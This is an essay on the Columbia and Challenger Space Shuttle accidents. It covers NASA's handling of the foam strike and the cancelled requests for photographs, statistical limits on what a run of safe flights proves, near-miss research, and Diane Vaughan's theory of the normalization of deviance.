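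NASA headquarters gave its staff a screensaver that counted down to the target launch date for Node 2. The Shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and more than half of their slides typically covered how many days the schedule had to spare before that launch. In December 2002 the program estimated that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the target did not change. Plans to save time included working over the holidays, adding a third shift and reducing testing.

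Senior managers told the Board that the schedule had not put undue pressure on the program. Many of the program's workers disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported them. It is harder to show that the schedule determined how NASA classified the foam loss on STS-112. The Board cited no document in which a manager chose the weaker label to protect the launch date, and wrote only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision. The evidence is stronger for Columbia's flight, when managers wrote to each other about the next launch.

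### The Debris Assessment Team

Photo analysts saw the strike the day after Columbia's launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in its ascent. One tracking camera had lost sight of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing, so nobody could see the damage. The analysts sent a report and a video clip to hundreds of people at NASA and its contractors.

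United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, classed the strike as "out-of-family", which required NASA and contractor engineers to analyze it together. Under NASA's procedures, these engineers should have formed a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and direction from the program's managers. Instead they became the Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha of Johnson and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, and the managers gave them little besides a deadline of 24 January.

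On the afternoon of 17 January, before anyone had analyzed the strike, a log entry recorded that some managers already had "low concern" about it and that the contractors would not work on it over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway. Another entry, on 20 January, noted that the debris seemed about the same size as the piece from STS-112. This comparison brought the strike closer to "in-family", although the STS-112 foam had hit a booster rather than a wing.

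### Crater

The Boeing engineers predicted the damage to the tiles with an equation called Crater, adapted from a 1966 formula for damage by micrometeoroids:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the piece of foam, and S and ρ₂ are the strength and density of the tile. V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the tile, and V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. For foam of a given shape and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

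NASA normally used Crater on launch day to judge small pieces of ice. The foam tests behind it used pieces of at most 3 cubic inches. The block that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times that size, and the team thought at the time that it might be 640 times. The block's density, speed and proportions were within Crater's tested range, but it was 6 inches thick, three times the upper limit. Nobody had tested larger debris because they did not believe debris that large could hit an orbiter.

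Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result because the program had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer, which is much stronger than the rest. Both points were true, but the overestimates came from tests with small pieces, and no test had shown whether the bottom layer could stop such a large block. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult Boeing's more experienced staff in California, who had just handed over responsibility for the work.

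The analysis of the carbon panels was weaker. It relied on a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice, which predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. The team considered a range of possible debris paths, and only one ended at a carbon panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers concluded that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They had no foam tests to support raising the limit to match that one path. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

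### Three requests for pictures

Better pictures could have shown the Debris Assessment Team where the foam had hit, and NASA could ask the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, for pictures. On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager, prompted by employees on the team, made the same request to Lambert Austin, who ran systems integration at Johnson. The team agreed that day that it needed pictures, and Rocha asked his superiors in the engineering directorate whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

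Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department about taking pictures of Columbia, and it began preparing. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about the request from Austin on 22 January. She called several managers to ask whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and each said no. None of them was on the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

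According to notes obtained by the Board, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She and other managers also thought the pictures would not be sharp enough. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone had asked.

The engineers took the cancellation as a response to their own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's. A manager had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", and most team members could not say what that meant. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they first had to show that it was bad enough to justify them. The Board said this reversed the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. Roger Boisjoly and Robert Lund had said the same about the night before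 Challenger's launch.

The labels also affected people outside the team. On 22 January, a safety manager at headquarters asked about pictures, and a colleague at Johnson said he had heard the strike was "in-family", although the contractor had classed it as out-of-family. O'Connor, who had challenged the foam rationale in October, left the decision to the Shuttle managers. A week later the Defense Department offered to help. William Readdy, by then NASA's head of space flight, accepted only if the work did not interfere with anything else because, he said, managers had already found no safety-of-flight issue, and the military took no pictures.

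### The Mission Management Team

Program rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days. On 21 January Ham told the team there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the flight. She was more interested in whether the earlier case for flying with foam loss had been good, because she was also a launch manager for the next mission, STS-114. After rereading the October charts, she wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is", though neither of them had questioned it at the review.

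She then told Smelser to address the foam at a meeting about STS-114, before he would have any new data. The Board concluded that she was thinking about the threat to the schedule. But on 22 January she also asked whether managers could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the vulnerable areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, said that a large enough piece could destroy the orbiter, but he expected only a gouge in two or three tiles. The managers had asked the right question and identified the danger, but they did not reconsider the request for pictures.

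On 24 January the engineers presented their results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. They found no safety-of-flight issue but stressed that their analysis was uncertain. An hour later McCormack summarized their work for Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and possible damage to a large area of tile, but no burn-through. Ham asked whether the damage was "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack agreed. He also said he saw no problem if the foam had hit a carbon panel. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the strike.

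The night before, a flight director had e-mailed the conclusion to Columbia's commander and pilot so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He wrote that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### The impact test

The investigators later fired foam at carbon panels, including in a July 2003 test. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board found that the test program caused damage ranging from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole. Based on estimates of its size, density and speed, the block that hit Columbia weighed about 1.7 pounds and carried roughly 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, although it struck at a shallow angle. The panels were far stronger than the original requirement of 0.006 foot-pounds, but impacts like Columbia's could still break them.

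The tests disproved the managers' belief that foam could not damage the carbon. The Board also found that the information available during the flight was "adequate to determine" the effect of the strike. This seems too strong, because the Board found elsewhere that NASA's tools could not evaluate such damage and that carbon panels are hard to analyze. The available information justified looking at the wing, but was probably not enough to predict the hole.

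### Whether NASA could have saved the crew

At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the damage. The study assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day of the flight, found them inconclusive and sent astronauts outside to inspect the wing on the fifth. Columbia had no robotic arm on this mission, and the crew could not see the damaged part of the wing from inside. By resting and conserving supplies, the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air would have run out.

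Atlantis was at Kennedy, 41 days from its planned launch. Technicians working around the clock could have readied it by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, leaving five days for a rescue. Atlantis would have carried four astronauts, and Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits. The Board called this plan "challenging but feasible". It would have required flawless preparation and a decision to expose a second crew to the same foam hazard.

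The alternative was a repair in which astronauts would have filled the hole with metal scavenged from the cabin, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze. NASA rated this "high risk", and its study assumed a hole 6 inches across, much smaller than the largest in the impact tests. Neither plan guaranteed the crew's survival, but the rescue plan contradicts the claim that pictures would have been useless. NASA needed to confirm the damage before the seventh day of the flight, and it canceled the request for pictures on that day.

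### Engineers and managers afterwards

On 22 January Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it because, he told the Board, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a Mission Control representative offered to pursue pictures through its own channels, but Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would still have to agree.

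Other engineers also held back. The Debris Assessment Team considered adding a slide about its need for pictures to the 24 January briefing but dropped the idea. Some members said they feared ridicule if they challenged the prevailing view. At Langley Research Center, Robert Daugherty worried that heat might flatten two tires before landing. He and a colleague at Johnson at first ruled out simulating such a landing because the Mission Management Team had not formally asked for it. They then planned to use a simulator after hours, since astronauts were training in it, and Daugherty eventually ran the simulated landings. He sent the favorable results to a wide group of engineers at Johnson but the worst ones only to his managers and a few colleagues.

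The engineers had also accepted the official conclusion. On 26 January Rocha reviewed the last part of the analysis, which covered the landing gear door, and reported that there was no safety-of-flight issue. At a meeting the next day he and several other engineers agreed, although most still wanted pictures. A manager who relied on their formal advice would have concluded that Columbia could land safely.

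After the accident, the managers said that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to report it. Their other reasons were that foam had hit orbiters for more than 20 years, a recent review had accepted the risk, and Schomburg had told them to expect only tile repairs. But Schomburg was an expert on tiles, not carbon panels, and the managers did not ask for a second opinion.

The Board replied that managers had a greater duty to make it possible for engineers to speak, and that managers had not heard the concerns partly because they had not asked. Ham said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures. She had called several people to find out who wanted them, but she never called the team.

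## What a run of safe flights can prove

After Columbia's loss, managers defended their judgment partly by saying that foam had hit orbiters for more than 20 years. Lawrence Mulloy had argued similarly about the booster seals, judging new damage by whether it was within the program's experience. Both arguments rest on the inference that if the Shuttle has survived a flaw many times, it can keep surviving it. We can use probability theory to measure how much a safe record supports that inference.

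### The bound for a run without losses

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The probability of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a dangerous vehicle sometimes has a long safe run, so statisticians ask how large *p* could be before the run became implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

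*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For runs of about 20 flights or more, 3/*n* is a good shortcut, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Challenger's last launch followed 24 flights without a loss. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate from that record is 11.7 percent per flight, or 12.5 percent using the rule of three (3/24). A Shuttle that failed on roughly one flight in eight or nine would therefore still have had about a 5 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The 87 safe flights between the two accidents give an upper bound of 3.4 percent, or about one flight in 30.

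The true risk could have been far below these bounds. The table gives the chance of each safe run at several levels of risk.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 87 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 3% |

The 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia were evidence against a risk of loss as high as 1 in 25 per flight. But the 24 safe flights before Challenger were likely at a risk of 1 in 100 and almost certain at 1 in 100,000, so they did little to show which figure was right. To show by flying alone that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss.

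### Flights that do not count

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from flight to flight. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, and no Shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F. For a launch that cold, *n* was zero, so the flight record set no limit on the risk. Counting the four flights at 63°F or below as similar gives an upper bound of 53 percent.

A past flight should be left out of *n* only if it differs in a way that could plausibly affect the danger. Every flight differs from the others in some way, so without this limit a critic could always reduce *n* to zero. Thiokol's engineers had a physical reason to expect trouble from cold, which hardens rubber, and all four of the coldest flights had come back with heat damage in a field joint.

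The same problem affects Jerry Smelser's argument to the October 2002 review that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But the immediate worry was a large piece of foam from the left bipod ramp, and NASA then knew of only four flights that had lost such a piece. Surviving four of these losses is compatible with a chance of up to 53 percent that the next one would be fatal. On one of the four flights, the foam had hit a booster and missed the orbiter.

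NASA had also relied on the good record of the Titan III's joints, but the Presidential Commission listed several differences between the two designs. The Titan had tighter insulation and O-rings molded in one piece, while the Shuttle's supplier glued its rings together from sections. Thiokol also planned to use each motor case up to 20 times. Even if the joints had been identical, a thousand successes would give an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the chance of failure per joint, or about 1.8 percent for a flight with six field joints.

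A safe record also proves less when people choose which successes to count. In his appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman described how NASA set a time limit for turbine blades in one of the main engine's fuel pumps. Normally, two samples had to run without failure for twice the permitted time. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, when the earliest cracks had appeared. When people complained that the margin was gone, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900, well above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

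### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had instead studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

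NASA officials answered that Ullian's rockets were unmanned. They wrote that a manned vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and that manned programs used engineering judgment where unmanned ones used numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that they cited the historical success of manned flight to defend their refusal to calculate probabilities from history.

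He collected separate estimates for the main engines:

| Source | Estimated chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were much more optimistic than Marshall's, so these figures do not show a simple split between engineers and managers. Feynman based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, equal to about 500 missions for one engine. He therefore thought the chance of losing a mission to unknown engine problems was at least 1 in 500, before adding the problems that engineers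 already knew about.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. The program changed the boosters after the first loss, so this rate is an average over different designs. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 31 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

In their 1990 study of the orbiter's heat tiles, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck divided the tiled surface into zones. For each zone, they estimated the chance that a tile would come off, that neighboring tiles would follow, that heat would then burn through the skin, and that this would destroy something the orbiter needed. They added up the zones and estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions. At that rate, a run of 87 safe flights has a probability of 92 percent, so the flight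 record could neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

However, this kind of analysis covers only the failures that analysts include in it, and the fatal damage to Columbia was to a carbon panel, not a tile.

### Damage without loss

Before Challenger, gas had damaged the booster seals on many flights. Damage can reveal a danger before anyone dies, so this record was more informative than a count of losses. Feynman wrote that unless the risk was tiny, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights. They had appeared on NASA's flights.

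Richard Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger "is little comfort for the next". The comparison overstates the risk for the shuttle's record as a whole. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player would survive 24 rounds only about once in 80 attempts, so 24 safe flights are good evidence that the overall risk per flight was lower than one in six. The comparison is much closer for the most worrying kind of damage. Gas had got past a primary O-ring in a field joint on only two flights, 51-C and 61-A, and two survivals are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 78 percent.

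When a flight landed safely with a damaged seal, the joint had tolerated that amount of damage on that occasion, which was mildly reassuring. But the joint had also not behaved as its designers intended, so they had misunderstood something about it, and nobody could be sure that the next damage would be as small. Which of these conclusions should weigh more depends on what engineers had predicted.

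In an invented example, an engineer thinks a joint is probably sound, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the vehicle on each flight. She sees a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw, which would raise the risk to 1 in 20. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59 percent per flight. The Shuttle then lands safely with a slightly eroded ring, a result that a flawed joint would produce half the time. The table applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to two different predictions about a *sound* joint.

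| Prediction made before the flight | Chance of this result if the joint is sound | Revised chance of a flaw | Revised risk per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound joint almost never erodes | 1% | 85% | 4.3% |
| A sound joint usually erodes slightly | 90% | 6% | 0.38% |

In the first case, the chance of a flaw is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%, where 0.05 is the probability of a flawed joint with this erosion and 0.009 is the probability of a sound joint with it. In the second case, the chance is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.81), or about 6%. The same ring from the same flight therefore raises the estimated risk in the first case and lowers it in the second.

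The erosion on STS-2 in 1981 belongs in the first row because neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. It was the most informative damage in the program up to then, but the Commission found that Marshall did not give it a tracking number in its problem system in 1982.

In 1984 Thiokol argued that limited erosion was normal, which moved later damage toward the second row. Engineers can legitimately revise a prediction this way if they have good independent evidence for the new one. Feynman's account of the erosion model suggests that much of the evidence was not independent, because the engineers had adjusted some of the model's numbers and then found that it agreed with the erosion they had seen. A model adjusted this way would match past damage whether or not the joint was sound.

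The nozzle O-ring from 51-B then eroded far past the predicted limit. That should have raised the estimated risk sharply, but Thiokol adopted the new depth as the worst case. If the limit rises to match the worst damage so far, reviewers can class almost any later damage as expected.

NASA handled the Shuttle's flight software differently. Programmers checked each piece of code as they built the software, and a separate group then tested the finished product as a skeptical customer would. NASA treated any error that group found as very serious and studied its origin. The group had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign of the slipping standards he had found in the boosters and engines, but he reported that managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program.

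### Experiments on near misses

Psychological experiments suggest that people tend to draw the reassuring conclusion even when they have little reason to. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, although luck had saved the near-miss mission.

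In another experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on the results. They could look up estimates of possible wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley showed all of them data on past failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often. Because both groups had the failure data, ordinary learning is a less likely explanation for the difference. The experiment did not reproduce a readiness review, where engineers argue over test results and decision-makers must answer to one another.

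*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) later found the effect outside spaceflight, in settings that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk. Using the researchers' terms, AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* calls a near miss "resilient" if people credit their own precautions and "vulnerable" if they credit luck. A review should therefore describe how the damage could have become fatal as well as how the vehicle survived it.

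AIHA describes safety professionals as nearly the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before an accident happens. But according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. His four studies tested whether people who think about an event more concretely are more prone to this neglect. If he is right, flight readiness reviews would have encouraged the mistake, since participants spent most of their time on the particular damage from the last flight.

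Organizations can influence whether people notice a near miss. A study of NASA's safety climate, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when a project seemed more significant.

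## Vaughan's explanation: the normalization of deviance

Unlike the people in the near-miss experiments, who made a choice in one sitting, NASA's managers and engineers decided together over years, with a written analysis at each step. They still came to accept damage that their designs were supposed to rule out. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA launched Challenger because its people conformed to the organization's rules and norms. She called their gradual acceptance of the damage the normalization of deviance.

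### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan had set out to study wrongdoing. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalled that in 1986 she was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and wanted another case from a large organization that did not seek a profit. Her working theory was that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, that their structure gives people the opportunity, and that regulators fail to deter them. The main volume of the Presidential Commission's report seemed to fit this theory. From that report, she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers".

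In the thirteenth month she checked this by comparing the three most controversial rule violations that the Commission had alleged with NASA's written procedures. She concluded that managers had followed the rules in all three cases. She dropped her hypothesis and began reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, asking what each had meant to the people who made it.

Vaughan had access to NASA's files because the Commission had made the agency hand them over. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified in public. She also obtained the engineering risk assessments for every Shuttle launch and, in 1992, interviewed the five NASA managers whom the Commission had criticized most, for four to eight hours each.

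Vaughan thought the Commission had misunderstood what NASA meant by "acceptable risk." Its members were shocked to find the phrase on the booster charts, but they had examined only those charts. She found it on charts for other parts of the Shuttle throughout the program. A 1981 safety document, written before the first flight, explained that some risk would remain after every precaution and that engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept it. To people at NASA, the phrase meant that someone had completed the required procedure.

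Vaughan made a similar point about the word "waive". Commissioners took it to mean "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed document recording an exception after an extra review. In her account, a launch constraint forced that review but did not forbid flight. This fits Lawrence Mulloy's handling of the O-ring constraint better than it fits Marshall's 1980 letter, which required a reason to think the problem would not recur.

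Her reading of Roger Boisjoly's 1985 memo is also debatable. She pointed out that "catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a failure, and that more than 700 Shuttle parts shared that category with the boosters, so managers would not have taken the word as a special alarm. But Boisjoly also wrote that it would be a "jump ball" whether a field joint held, which was a judgment about likelihood.

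Vaughan blamed the Commission's errors on haste and hindsight. Its members had a few months to finish, so staff briefed them on what mattered, and the briefings left out context. She wrote that 15 working engineers joined the teleconference before the launch, but the Commission took testimony from only the seven who had opposed launching.

### The three parts of the explanation

The *production of culture*, one of three parts of Vaughan's theory, is the process by which the people who worked on the boosters came to share the belief that the damage was an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had jointly decided to keep flying, although she had expected to find that managers had overruled engineers for years. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written many of the earlier charts that justified flying. She described the result as "an incremental descent into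 poor judgment".

The *culture of production* is the outside pressures and professional habits that made it seem normal to trade safety against cost and schedule. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the Shuttle program and judged the agency by its efficiency. Engineers also learn in training and at work to expect tight budgets, respect the chain of command and meet production goals. Vaughan argued that managers and engineers shared this outlook because nearly all the managers had trained as engineers. A booster project manager told her he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the seals, because NASA lost expensive boosters if the parachutes failed, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

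*Structural secrecy* concerns the people outside the booster group. In *System Effects*, Vaughan defined it as the way an organization's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee the work, even if nobody conceals anything. Top administrators knew that O-rings were burning, but they relied on project staff to tell them how much it mattered. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest reviews shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. Safety staff depended on the program for money and authority, and outside advisers visited too rarely to form their own view.

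The production of culture explains how the belief formed, the culture of production explains why the group kept acting on it, and structural secrecy explains why nobody else corrected it. Vaughan held that none of these would have been enough alone.

The three factors also reinforced one another. Once the group had classed O-ring damage as acceptable, money and engineers' time went to problems that looked worse, so the group gathered little new data on the seals. Senior reviewers received a short summary of the group's conclusion and approved it. The group could then cite that approval the next time, although the reviewers had added no evidence.

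Vaughan concluded that the same explanation fit the teleconference on the night before the launch, which she had not expected. She reconstructed the call from the accounts of all 34 participants. The argument was heated, but both sides followed the usual rules about what counted as data and who had the right to decide, and so accepted unprecedented cold as one more tolerable departure. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, however, thought that one rule had clearly obliged Marshall to tell him about the dispute.

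### The five-step cycle

In the decision history Vaughan found a sequence of five steps that recurred from launch to launch. The erosion on mission 41-B, in February 1984, illustrates it:

1. A signal of potential danger appears. Technicians find that gas has burned two O-rings.
2. Somebody officially acknowledges the danger. Thiokol files a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Thiokol calculates the deepest possible erosion and argues that a ring could survive it.
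4. Managers officially accept the risk. The Level I review approves the next flight with the possibility of some erosion.
5. The Shuttle launches. Mission 41-C returns safely in April.

The safe landing made the decision a precedent. Before 41-B, reviewers had asked why gas was touching the rings at all. Afterward, they had a numerical limit and a successful flight that seemed to support it, so they asked whether new damage was worse than the damage they had already accepted. A year later, Mulloy cited the 41-C review when he argued for flying after 51-C.

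The number of flights with abnormal nozzle-joint erosion depends on the standard used. Gas eroded a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint on ten flights before Challenger's last. The designers had expected no erosion, so by their standard the joint performed wrongly on all ten. Only four of the ten (41-B, 41-D, 51-D and 51-B) had deeper erosion than any earlier flight, and none of the five after 51-B did. Reviewers also had Thiokol's calculations, so they did not judge erosion only by comparing it with earlier flights.

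The standard fell without anyone having to decide to lower it. Each group of reviewers compared new damage with the last exception, and no step in the cycle required them to return to the original requirement. A review can guard against this by making both comparisons.

Vaughan also argued that the timing of repeated damage kept it from alarming people. Some signals were *mixed*, because a flight with damage was often followed by flights without any, and engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Others were *weak*, because the damage seemed to come from a rare event, such as the unusual cold before 51-C. As damage became frequent, the signals became *routine*, and engineers took the pattern to mean that the joint was behaving as predicted.

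### What the term does not cover

Writers often use "normalization of deviance" to mean habitual rule-breaking. Bakhtiari (2023), in *Lessons from the Titan submersible*, applied it to hospital staff who bypass safety protocols when they are short of time. In Vaughan's account, NASA managers followed the protocol, and the deviance was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. The managers' decisions looked deviant to outsiders, but to the managers themselves only after the accident. Vaughan did think the concept could help explain how respectable people drift into real misconduct, so her objection would be to treating misconduct as part of the definition.

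Complacency is also a poor description of what happened. The booster group ran tests, built models and argued over charts after most incidents, and much of that work was careful. NASA also delayed launches often, postponing Challenger's last flight three times and the previous Shuttle flight seven times. Vaughan noted that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

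Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette implies a third possibility, a deliberate gamble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because a person playing roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's managers thought that analysis had shown the flights to be safe. But Feynman was describing the logic of relying on past survival, which can be just as bad when people feel no danger.

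These distinctions affect the remedy. An organization can punish rule-breakers, retrain complacent staff and replace reckless managers. But Vaughan argued that replacing people would have achieved little at NASA, because newcomers in the same posts would have faced the same precedents and pressures.

Some cases only partly fit Vaughan's explanation. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, includes a clinician who found on arrival that the process for requesting blood for transfusion was looser than at his previous workplaces. After a while, he said, you accept that "this is the way that the policy works here". He had come to see as normal something that once struck him as wrong, which is close to Vaughan's idea, but he was a newcomer learning an existing norm. Vaughan's process would explain how the hospital had acquired that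 norm, which his account doesn't cover. He described no series of reviews in which anyone relaxed a stricter standard, and the hospital may never have had one.

### The Columbia investigation

The foam strikes on the Shuttle are a much clearer case of normalized deviance, because managers officially accepted damage that NASA's specification prohibited and judged later foam losses by earlier ones. Days after the Columbia accident, the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam, discounted it as the probable cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

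Vaughan ended her book by warning that budget cuts and production pressure were returning to NASA, and she later described the warning as a prediction of another accident. The pattern behind the loss of Columbia supports her theory more strongly than the loss itself. The loss is only modest evidence, because anyone who put the risk at 1 in 100 per flight would also have expected another loss eventually.

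Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* (2006) describes how the Columbia investigators came to use her work. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, read her book two weeks after the accident and circulated it among his colleagues. By the time she testified in Houston on 23 April 2003, the members studying NASA's decisions had already concluded that foam was another example of normalization. She joined the staff at the end of June. Gehman told her that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", so she offered to write a trial chapter to persuade him. He accepted it in July, and it became chapter 8 of the report, "History As Cause". The Board gave the organizational causes the same weight as the foam.

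The chapter describes the same pattern in both histories. Engineers met an anomaly that the design did not allow for, concluded that the vehicle could tolerate it, and so set a precedent. They then took later damage as evidence that the design was behaving as expected. The experience base "functioned as an elastic waistband", stretching to hold ever larger departures from the original design. Each history had a late warning that engineers at first took seriously and then played down. After 51-C in 1985 they decided that such cold was unlikely to recur, and they reasoned in the same way after a large piece of bipod foam hit a booster in October 2002. NASA did not run the tests that it would soon need, on cold O-rings before Challenger or on foam hitting the front edge of a wing before Columbia.

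The Board also looked at problems that NASA had not normalized. NASA had stopped flying, sometimes for months, over damaged wiring and over cracks in a metal ball inside a strut assembly. The schedule was tight then too, so production pressure alone cannot explain how NASA handled foam. Vaughan argues that these faults had an obvious link to losing the vehicle, whereas foam and O-ring damage was ambiguous and the Shuttle seemed to tolerate it. This is plausible but risks being circular, because foam may have looked ambiguous in 2002 partly because managers had spent twenty years classifying it as minor.

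The accidents differed in several ways, according to the Board:

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| When the damage became normal | after flights began | before the first flight, when NASA budgeted for replacing tiles |
| Earlier warnings on paper | a series of increasingly worried memos | no similar trail about foam |
| The last debate | before launch, in one evening | after launch, over days |
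| Who took part | 34 people on one conference call | many groups at several centers, often by e-mail |
| Safety staff | absent | present, but they only listened and agreed |

The lack of worried memos about foam suggests that normalization had gone further than with the O-rings, since the engineers who knew the subject had stopped objecting. Vaughan had pointed out this difference between the two cases in her April testimony. At that time she had seen no sign that schedule pressure directly affected the decisions about Columbia, but a field investigator's report later convinced her that it had.

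The form of the last debate is harder to explain by conformity. On the night before Challenger's launch, people fell back on the strict habits of a readiness review. During Columbia's flight, the Mission Management Team met irregularly and let informal influence shape its conclusions, but held the engineers to formal procedure. Vaughan herself wrote that the Board's statement of the organizational causes of Columbia's loss described Challenger perfectly, except for its reference to an informal chain of command that worked outside the rules.

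The chapter overstates the similarity between the two cases at one point. The Board wrote that NASA had raised the booster joint to Criticality 1 and later demoted it to 1R, much as managers gave foam a weaker label in 2002. The Presidential Commission's documents show no demotion, only that Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint under the outdated 1R label.

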